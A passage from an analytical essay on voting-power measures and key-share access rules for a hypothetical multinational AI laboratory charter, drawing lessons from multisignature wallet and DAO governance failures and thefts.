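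The charter has the same trade-off on a smaller scale. With the funding quota at 65, A can prevent any training run but could turn only 21 of the 43 losing coalitions, or 49 percent, into winning ones by joining them. With a quota of 51, A would lose its veto, but it could turn 81 percent of losing coalitions into winning ones and defeat 81 percent of winning coalitions by leaving them.

Blocs can also shift power. Most IMF members share an executive director, who casts the group's votes as a unit. *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF* finds that this system gives disproportionate power to some smaller European countries, particularly Belgium and the Netherlands. Suppose E and F pooled their 13 votes in the charter and decided by majority how to use them. E has 8 of the 13, so it would control the bloc, and F would become a dummy. A and any two of B, C, D and the bloc could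 fund a training run. Everyone would have the same number of votes as before, but E's power would double to 13.0 percent and B's would fall from 19.6 to 13.0 percent.

### Penrose's square-root rule

The members need a target to judge whether a distribution of power is fair. The natural target for the charter is power in proportion to contributions. Penrose instead wanted every citizen to have the same influence through their government, whichever country they lived in.

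A citizen's influence depends on the chance of being decisive in a national vote and the chance that the government is then decisive in the international body. If N citizens vote by tossing coins, one of them is decisive when the others split evenly. The chance of that is about √(2/(πN)), which is one in 1,250 for a million voters and one in 2,500 for four million. A citizen of the larger country therefore has half the influence at home, although the country has four times as many voters. To give citizens of both countries equal influence, the larger country's government needs twice the chance of being decisive. In general, a government's power should grow with the square root of its population.

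Germany has about 123 times Luxembourg's population, so by this rule it should have about 11 times the power in the EU Council. The votes needed to produce that power have to be calculated separately.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that citizens vote like independent coin tosses. If every level of national support for a motion were equally likely, a citizen's chance of being decisive would be one in N. Governments would then need power in proportion to population, and Germany would need 123 times as much as Luxembourg. Real voters share news and party loyalties, so their votes are not independent. The square-root rule is therefore a weak basis for an exact formula, and it does not apply to a laboratory whose members want influence in proportion to what they paid.

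### Working back from power to weights

Once the members have agreed on a target, they can look for weights that produce it. *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation* (2012) defines this as finding the weights and quota whose Banzhaf indices come as close as possible to the target. Leech uses a simple iterative method:

new weights = old weights + λ × (target power − current power)

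Each step adds weight to members with too little power and removes it from those with too much, with λ setting the size of the change. The calculation repeats until the power matches the target. Leech found that to hold 17.55 percent of the power, the United States would need 14.06 percent of the votes under a simple majority but almost 70 percent under the 85 percent rule, so no single set of weights achieves the target under both rules. A joint laboratory could use different weights for each kind of decision, since each kind needs its own key anyway.

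Reweighting can also remove a veto. If the United States had 14.06 percent of the votes, the other members would have 85.94 percent and could pass major decisions without it. The same thing happens in the charter. Suppose the members want their power over funding to match their votes, and take one reweighting step with λ equal to 1. A's weight falls from 40 to 34.3, which leaves the other five with 65.7, just enough to fund a training run without A. The step also makes the overall match with the target slightly worse. Members who want to keep a veto should secure it with a mandatory share before they adjust the weights.

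With few members, most targets are impossible to hit exactly. Three members can divide Banzhaf power in only four ways, apart from who gets which share:

- One member has all of it.
- Two have half each.
- All three have a third.
- One has 60 percent and the others 20 each.

If they want 50, 30 and 20 percent, the closest they can get is 60, 20 and 20.

The charter's target of 40, 20, 15, 12, 8 and 5 percent can't be met exactly either. Each member's power is its number of swings divided by the total number of swings, so the total would have to be a multiple of 100. A member's swings equal the number of winning coalitions that include it minus the number that don't, because adding the member to a winning coalition produces another winning coalition in which the member has no swing. A winning coalition of s members therefore adds s − (6 − s), or 2s − 6, to the total. The total is at most 60,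 which it reaches when every coalition of four or more members wins and no smaller one does.

A computer can still find the closest rule. *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem* (2012) reports that step-by-step methods like Leech's often give excellent results, but researchers have rarely tested them systematically. These methods can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) avoids this by turning the search into an integer program, an optimization problem with whole-number unknowns that software can solve exactly. For six members, a computer could try every weighted rule, since Kurz counted only 1,111 essentially different ones.

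### Moving the quota instead

Changing the quota can bring power closer to the target without changing anyone's votes. This may be easier to negotiate, because votes usually follow from contributions the members have already settled. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* tested IMF quotas from 50 to 87 percent and found the closest match between power and votes at 58 or 60 percent, depending on the measure. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.94 percent of the power, but only 26 percent of possible coalitions could pass a decision, compared with about half under a simple majority.

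The charter's funding rule is also sensitive to its quota. The table gives each member's Banzhaf power.

| Quota | Winning coalitions | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 32 | 54.2% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 65 | 21 | 45.7% | 19.6% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 66 or 67 | 19 | 43.2% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| 81 | 7 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 19.2% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 3.8% |

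Raising the quota from 65 votes to 66 stops two coalitions, ABF and ADEF, from winning, because each has exactly 65 votes. C then has more power than D, and E has more than F. The differences between power and votes, added up over the six members, fall from 14.3 to 9.1 percentage points, the smallest total for any quota from 51 to 100. A two-thirds quota of 67 votes has the same effect.

F would have reason to object, because it would be decisive in only one coalition, ACEF, and its power would drop to 2.3 percent although it pays for 5 percent of the votes. Members who care about such differences should agree on the quota before anyone deals the shares, because old shares keep working at the old quota.

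### Objections to power indices

Political scientists have long disputed whether these indices are useful for understanding real institutions. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, object that the indices either leave out what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable results, and that no index can account for who sets the agenda.

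Members don't vote independently. Suppose F relies on A for its defence and always votes the same way. A then controls 45 votes and needs only B, or any two of C, D and E, to fund a training run. E would be decisive as often as C or D, and F would have no independent influence.

Felsenthal and Machover answer that a constitution should not depend on current alliances, because governments and their interests change. Britain and Spain may disagree about fishing but agree on something else. Leech similarly argues that the indices are meant for designing institutions, not predicting behaviour. This is a good reason to leave alliances out of the voting rule, but a member deciding whether to accept the rule should still consider them. F should want to know both its power without alliances and its power if two larger members always vote together.

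Garrett and Tsebelis also ask why the EU's Mediterranean governments would ever have pooled their votes, since doing so would have lowered their combined Banzhaf index from about 32 to 25 percent. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the index measures only relative power. The bloc's chance of being decisive would have been 35.5 percent, more than the 32.5 percent sum of its members' separate chances, although they warn against reading much into that sum. A state considering such a bloc should therefore look at the bloc's chance of being decisive as well as its index.

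Agenda setting matters less for cryptographic key shares than for a legislature. If the treaty let only the laboratory's director propose a transfer of weights, A, B, C and E could still decrypt them together without a proposal. The list of authorized coalitions therefore fully describes who can decrypt the weights, but not who shapes the laboratory's ordinary decisions. In those decisions, the right to draft motions may give more influence than several votes, and the Banzhaf index of the members' voting rule does not measure that influence. Felsenthal and Machover suggest modelling several interacting bodies as one composite voting rule, but this describes whose consent is necessary better than it describes the advantage of moving first.

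Critics also challenge the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, argue that the results depend on how the possible states of the world are divided. The economist Max Albert went further in 2003 and called the approach "measurement without theory". The charter partly supports these criticisms, since A's power over funding is 45.7 percent if every coalition is equally likely and 58.3 percent if every order of joining is equally likely.

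Felsenthal and Machover defend the Banzhaf measure with a model in which each voter has a preferred position and supports either the proposal or the status quo, whichever is closer to it. If the positions are random and the space of positions is symmetrical, a voter's power in this model is a fixed multiple of its Banzhaf measure. The model can also include known preferences, but they concede that choosing realistic ones is difficult. Their result shows that the Banzhaf measure is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the members, but it doesn't show that the measure is accurate when their preferences are partly known.

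The two most serious findings for a treaty, that a member is a dummy or that a member has a veto, do not depend on these probabilities. A dummy has no power under either index, and a member with a veto is decisive in every winning coalition, however likely each coalition is. Differences of a few percentage points deserve much less confidence.

### Before accepting the shares

Power figures cannot replace a comparison of the coalitions. With the careless rounding described earlier, A's Banzhaf power over funding is 44 percent instead of 45.7, which looks like a harmless change, but A has lost its veto. Each delegation should therefore run the following checks with its own software:

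1. List the treaty's winning coalitions from its text, without consulting the dealer's files.
2. Work out the authorized coalitions from the shares as issued, including the number each member holds and every threshold. Check the delivered shares against their published fingerprints, and have the dealer's software share a test secret so that members can try to recover it.
3. Compare the two lists. For the funding rule, it is enough to check that the seven minimal winning coalitions can recover the key and that the seven largest losing ones cannot.
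4. Look for dummies, which belong to no minimal winning coalition. A state that is paying for votes should know before it ratifies the treaty that they can never matter.
5. Look for members that belong to every minimal winning coalition, as A does for funding, and ask whether the treaty meant to give each of them a veto.
6. Look for any member that can act alone.
7. Calculate both power indices and compare them with the members' contributions. If a member pays more than another for the same power, either the quota or the price may need to change.
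8. Repeat the checks for likely changes, such as a revised contribution, a lasting alliance or a new member, whose arrival could end A's veto over funding.

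## What multisignature wallets and DAOs show

Cryptocurrency businesses already protect large sums with rules much like the charter's, and thieves constantly test those rules. A *multisignature wallet* is a blockchain account that moves funds only when enough of its owners sign. A *DAO*, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a body whose members vote with tokens, usually ones that anybody can buy, and whose programs on the blockchain carry out the result. In both, the computers that maintain the blockchain normally check separate signatures or votes and apply the rule themselves, like the counting programs described earlier, instead of using key shares. But many of the largest thefts exploited the people, screens and servers around the rule, and a joint laboratory with key shares would depend on those too.

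### Weighted signers on public ledgers

Accounts on Stellar, a payment network, have voting rules close to the charter's. According to Stellar's *Signatures and Multisig*, an account can give each signer a weight and set separate thresholds for three classes of operation. Payments must meet the medium threshold, and changes to the list of signers must meet the high one. In one example, any of three people can make a payment from a joint account, but all three must agree to change the signers.

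A laboratory could copy this design for its own machines and use one set of weights for both funding and deployment. If A has a weight of 15, B has 6, C and D have 5 each, and E and F have 4 each, a threshold of 25 gives exactly the charter's funding rule and a threshold of 28 gives its deployment rule. For example, A, B and E have a combined weight of 25, so they can fund a training run but not deploy a model.

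The halting rule does not fit these weights. E and F must be able to halt a model together, so the threshold could be at most 8, which A could meet alone. Any other weights that satisfy the funding rule would have the same problem. That rule requires A to outweigh C, D and E together, and C to outweigh F, so A always outweighs E and F together. Halting therefore needs its own weights as well as its own mechanism.

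The XRP Ledger, another payment network, allows each account one list of 1 to 32 signers, with weights of up to 65,535 and a single quota, called the quorum. The charter's votes and its funding quota of 65 could go into such a list unchanged. XRP Ledger's *Multi-Signing* gives the example of a company with a quota of 3, where the chief executive has a weight of 3, vice presidents 2 each and directors 1 each. This rule is hierarchical because a vice president can always stand in for a director. The ledger's developers may later allow several lists per account, but for now each of the charter's decisions would need its own account, just as it needs its own key.

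Safe, a widely used wallet on the Ethereum blockchain, counts all signers equally. Members could imitate weighted votes by registering different numbers of addresses, but a thief who stole the keys to some of a member's addresses could then weaken that member's veto, as with virtual shares.

LayerZero, a system that carries messages between blockchains, supports vetoes directly. Each application chooses verifiers to confirm its messages, and every "required" verifier must agree, along with a minimum number of "optional" ones (LayerZero Labs, *KelpDAO Incident Report*, 2026). The charter's deployment rule fits this form because it requires A and any three of the other five members. The transfer rule doesn't fit, because it needs one member from each of two pairs and LayerZero sets a single minimum for all the optional verifiers.

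To save computing time, Stellar also rejects a transaction with more signatures than it needs. An extra signature can therefore make a payment fail, an apparent breach of monotonicity. Opponents cannot use this to block a payment, because the supporters can remove the extra signature and resubmit it.

Accounts on both ledgers start with a master key that can act alone, so the owners don't have joint control until they disable it. Stellar warns that doing this in the wrong order can lock them out permanently. In a joint laboratory, the equivalent would be a setup key that the chip manufacturer or the host keeps after installation. Delegations should confirm that no such key still works before they work on the members' weights.

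### Emergency powers

Compound, a lending program on Ethereum, has a "pause guardian", a wallet that has required four of six signatures. The guardian can suspend new loans and deposits, but only a vote of the token holders can resume them. Borrowers can still repay and depositors can still withdraw during a pause, so pausing by mistake does limited harm.

When MakerDAO, which issues a currency pegged to the dollar, introduced its current design in 2019, holders of 50,000 of its roughly one million voting tokens could shut down the whole system without a vote. They had to give up those tokens permanently, which discouraged frivolous shutdowns. Later votes raised the number of tokens required. The charter could similarly require a member to give up something of value to order a halt, though a poor member might then hesitate to order a justified one.

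Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has a Security Council of twelve members. Any nine can change the network's core programs immediately, as Robby Greenfield notes in a reply to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Any four can therefore block an emergency action. Because this threshold for approval is high, the council's advantage comes from its small size and the lack of a waiting period.

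The council used this power after thieves took tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, on 18 April 2026. It froze 30,766 ether that the thieves held on Arbitrum, worth about $71.1 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's statement dates the freeze to 11:26 pm Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block had reported it just after midnight on the morning of the 21st, so it must have happened on the 20th. By then almost 58 hours had passed since the theft, and the council could not freeze the other three-quarters of the money.

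The council froze the ether by briefly changing a core program so that it could send a transaction in the thieves' name, which moved the ether to a locked address. It then restored the original program. Greenfield supported the freeze but pointed out that the council could have impersonated anyone, and that nothing in the system limits this power to recovering stolen funds. If the charter's halt orders worked by installing new software, E and F could use them to do far more than halt a model. The laboratory's chips should accept only a fixed stop command from E and F.

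Releasing the ether took much longer. In May, the token holders backed a plan to use it for KelpDAO's losses, with 90.96 percent in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless estimated that the remaining steps, including another vote and several waiting periods, would take 35 days, which is close to the 30-day halt suggested earlier for the charter.

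On 1 May, a federal court in New York barred Arbitrum's DAO from moving the ether, Unchained reported. Families with more than $877 million in unpaid judgments against North Korea had argued that the ether was North Korean property because the country's hackers had held it. The court later eased the order, but Aave, the company due to take custody of the ether, agreed to remain bound by it. Similarly, a halted model would sit on machines in some country, and a court there could decide what happened to it whatever the treaty said about restarting.

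After an attack on Neutron, a smaller blockchain, the operators of a connected network, Cosmos Hub, halted Cosmos Hub for about 24 hours, White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. They moved 1.73 million Cosmos Hub tokens from the attacker's wallet to one that several of their companies controlled jointly. This limited the loss, but everyone else on the network also had to wait.

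### Where the failures began

The table shows what approval each system required and where it failed.

| Case | Loss | Approval required | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | Over $600 million | 5 of 9 validators | Distribution of keys: one company could use five |
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | About $182 million | Two-thirds of votes | Voting rule: it counted borrowed votes |
| Compound, July 2024 | None, with $24 million at stake | Majority of votes cast | Voting rule: low turnout was enough |
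| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Several signers | Signers' screens |
| Drift, April 2026 | $285–296 million | 2 of 5 signers | Signing process, with a low threshold and no delay |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | 1 verifier | Verifier's data, with no second verifier |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Automated signing system | Control of that system |
| Neutron | $1.8 million | Vote of token holders | Voting rule: votes were too cheap |
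| Chainflip | $12 million | 100 of 150 validators | Protection of the key, cause unpublished |

### Signers who approved the wrong thing

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether in a Safe wallet. Attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. On 21 February 2025, the page displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the staff were actually signing a change to the wallet's program that gave the attackers control. The attackers stole about 400,000 ether. The access structure worked as designed, since the required number of genuine signers had signed.

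Drift, a trading platform, had a security council of five members, any two of whom could change the platform's administrator without a delay. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs how an attacker exploited this rule. Transactions on Solana, Drift's blockchain, normally expire within minutes of signing, but an optional feature keeps them valid indefinitely. By 23 March 2026, the attacker had apparently tricked two council members into signing transactions that used this feature. Drift then replaced a council member on 27 March, which made those signatures useless. By 30 March, the attacker had the two signatures needed from the new council.

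On 1 April, about a minute after Drift completed a test withdrawal, the attacker submitted the signed transactions and became the platform's administrator, although nobody had stolen the signers' keys. The attacker made the platform accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans, inflated the token's price, raised the withdrawal limits and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. BlockSec put the loss at $285.3 million, and Drift later listed $295.7 million in stolen assets.

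Replacing a council member cancelled the old signatures because the blockchain checks signatures against the current list of signers. But old key shares, even after being replaced, would still decrypt any surviving copy of the weights encrypted under the old key.

Four Pillars (2026) blames Drift's low threshold and lack of other safeguards. A higher threshold helps if each signer makes mistakes independently. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of fooling each of five signers, the attacker will fool at least two of them 26 percent of the time, but will fool at least four less than 1 percent of the time. A higher threshold helps much less if every signer relies on the same altered web page, as at Bybit, because one deception can fool them all.

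Drift's new rules require signers to use dedicated devices and to check each transaction outside the main signing software. They also impose delays on critical changes and forbid signatures that never expire. The charter's members could go further by having each government use its own software to display an order before an official signs it. A delay would also suit deployment orders, since the chips can enforce it, but a halt should take effect immediately.

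### Many keys behind one system

Exchanges keep some funds in "hot wallets", which are connected to the internet so customers can withdraw quickly. An automated system checks and signs each withdrawal. On 29 October 2026, attackers drained most of about $6.3 billion from Binance's hot wallets in roughly 20 minutes, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026). They had rehearsed the final version of their program about four hours earlier.

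The stolen funds were on about ten blockchains, which use different types of key and signature. According to International Business Times' *Binance Hack Explained*, the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs concluded that the attackers had most likely made Binance's signing system approve their transactions. Binance first suspected an engineer's laptop, then said it had found further points of entry, and had not published a full explanation by 30 October. Donnelly (2026) writes in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that Bitget, another exchange, lost $387 million in the same way in September.

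A joint laboratory could make this mistake with its chip licences. If six governments had to approve a renewal every week, each would be tempted to let a server sign whatever the secretariat sent. Anyone who controlled the secretariat's system could then obtain all six signatures. That might be tolerable for routine renewals if any government could switch off its server immediately. Deployment and transfer orders, however, should always need a person's approval.

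Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, divided its signing key among 150 validators, 100 of whom had to cooperate to sign, and replaced the key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that an attacker still took about $12 million with a transaction signed by that key. Chainflip told the attacker that it had identified how the key was exposed but did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay in the cryptography, the software or the way validators stored their parts. The case still shows that a high threshold does not guarantee that the key itself won't leak.

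Ronin, a bridge that moved funds between blockchains for players of an online game, required five of its nine validators to approve a withdrawal. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. A fifth belonged to a DAO that had temporarily allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf in late 2021, and nobody withdrew that permission when the arrangement ended. In March 2022, hackers who had broken into Sky Mavis used all five, and nobody noticed for six days. Despite the five-of-nine rule, the real access structure let one company act alone. Delegations checking their own laboratory should therefore ask who can use each share as well as who officially holds it.

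KelpDAO's bridge depended on a single verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran. According to LayerZero Labs, attackers tricked one of its developers into installing malicious software on 6 March 2026 and later altered two groups of servers that supplied the verifier's data. The servers returned correct data to the company's monitoring tools but false data to the verifier. On 18 April, the attackers overloaded an outside data provider, which left the verifier relying only on the altered servers. About an hour later, the verifier confirmed a message that nobody had sent, and the bridge released 116,500 tokens.

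The two companies dispute who was responsible for the single verifier. LayerZero Labs writes that KelpDAO had reduced the requirement from two verifiers to one. KelpDAO replied that using one verifier "followed LayerZero's documented defaults" (crypto.news, 2026). OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, found no fault in the programs themselves. LayerZero Labs now refuses to act as the only required verifier for any application.

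A second verifier would have helped only if it used different data. The same applies to a vote on deploying a model. If all six governments base their decision on one safety report from the laboratory's own staff, anyone who can falsify that report may get six genuine signatures.

### Borrowed, bought and missing votes

Beanstalk, another issuer of a currency pegged to the dollar, allowed an emergency proposal to take effect after one day if it had two-thirds of the votes. In April 2022, an attacker proposed transferring Beanstalk's assets to itself. A day later, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which it had to repay within the same transaction. It exchanged the money for voting power, passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

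The votes were counted exactly as the designers had specified, so the voting rule itself was at fault. Most large DAOs now record how many tokens each person holds before voting begins, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026). An attacker who borrows tokens after that gets no votes from them.

Recording balances in advance does not stop someone from buying tokens and keeping them until the vote. The attacker on Neutron spent only $20,200 on tokens to win control of programs holding $9.5 million. Neutron had gone into maintenance mode, and its tokens had become cheap but still carried votes over other people's money. A joint laboratory would have a similar problem if a member stopped contributing or lost interest in the project but kept its full share of the key.

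Compound's Proposal 289 passed without a trick of this kind. In July 2024, a group of large token holders proposed moving 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into a fund the group had designed. The vote was 682,191 to 633,636. Holders voted only about 13 percent of all tokens, so less than 7 percent were enough to win. The group gave up the plan after an outcry and a promise to consider paying income to token holders. The charter's funding rule requires 65 percent of all votes, not just of those cast, so it would have blocked such a proposal.

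### Turnout and concentration in DAOs

Low turnout is normal in DAOs. *Concave is the New Linear* cites research finding that holders typically vote only about 5 percent of the tokens in circulation. *QOC DAO* (2025) cites turnout of 20 to 30 percent on critical votes, but measures it as a share of token holders rather than tokens. It also reports that in many DAOs, fewer than ten participants hold more than half of the voting power.

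*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes a study of 872 DAOs in which a DAO's own developers, administrators and other contributors had enough votes on average to decide alone in 7.54 percent of them, or about 66. It also cites research by Cong and colleagues, who found that the managers of proposals made a market-adjusted return of 9.5 percent by trading on what they knew, while other voters made no significant short-term gains.

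Many DAOs let members delegate their votes in the hope of raising turnout. But according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), delegation often makes voting power more unequal. Popular websites let users sort delegates by the votes they already have and offer little help in finding one who shares their views. The wording and layout of the ballot may also affect votes. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) found that an option's support is associated with its position on the ballot and with the proposal author's choice. This doesn't prove that the layout changes votes, but it supports the critics of power indices who stress agenda setting.

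Large majorities are also hard to interpret. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) notes that high approval and quick decisions can be signs of trust, concentrated power, or both. If the charter's members approved every deployment unanimously, outsiders could not tell whether they agreed or A had settled the matter beforehand.

### What carries over to states

The evidence on turnout and bought tokens applies least to a treaty. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) studied 48 DAOs that anybody could join by buying tokens or earning them through work. A treaty has a short list of known members, each with a ministry whose job is to vote, and nobody can briefly borrow A's 40 votes. But states can still buy one another's support with aid or trade. Forethought's plan would also sell equity to countries in stages, so a rich member could pay for an ally's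 purchase shortly before an important vote. The treaty could reduce this risk by making new votes count only after a waiting period.

The evidence on stolen approvals applies much better to a joint laboratory, because the attackers were often working for a state. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, two security companies, attribute the KelpDAO theft to North Korea with high confidence. Mandiant also linked the Drift attack to North Korea, according to Drift, and TRM Labs linked the Binance attack to it. A joint laboratory would attract at least this much effort, possibly from governments with larger intelligence services.

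States can also apply pressure that an anonymous thief cannot. Drift plans to disclose its signers' identities only to people who need to know them, but everyone would know which governments hold shares in a joint laboratory. A large member could threaten a small one until it signed. The signature would be valid, and no counting program or key-share scheme could distinguish it from one given willingly.

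A host state could seize the laboratory's machines or replace the software that checks the members' votes. Blockchain controls can also be overridden. Arbitrum's council moved ether without its holder's signature, and the operators of Cosmos Hub moved tokens out of an attacker's wallet. Both actions required several independent people or companies to cooperate, whereas a government with soldiers at the only data centre could act alone.

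The greatest difference is that stolen cryptocurrency can sometimes be frozen, whereas nobody could freeze stolen model weights. Stolen cryptocurrency is useful only while a blockchain accepts the thief's transactions, so someone may still be able to block them. Companies that issue currencies pegged to the dollar helped freeze roughly half of the assets stolen from Binance. Donnelly estimates that the attackers still hold $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze.
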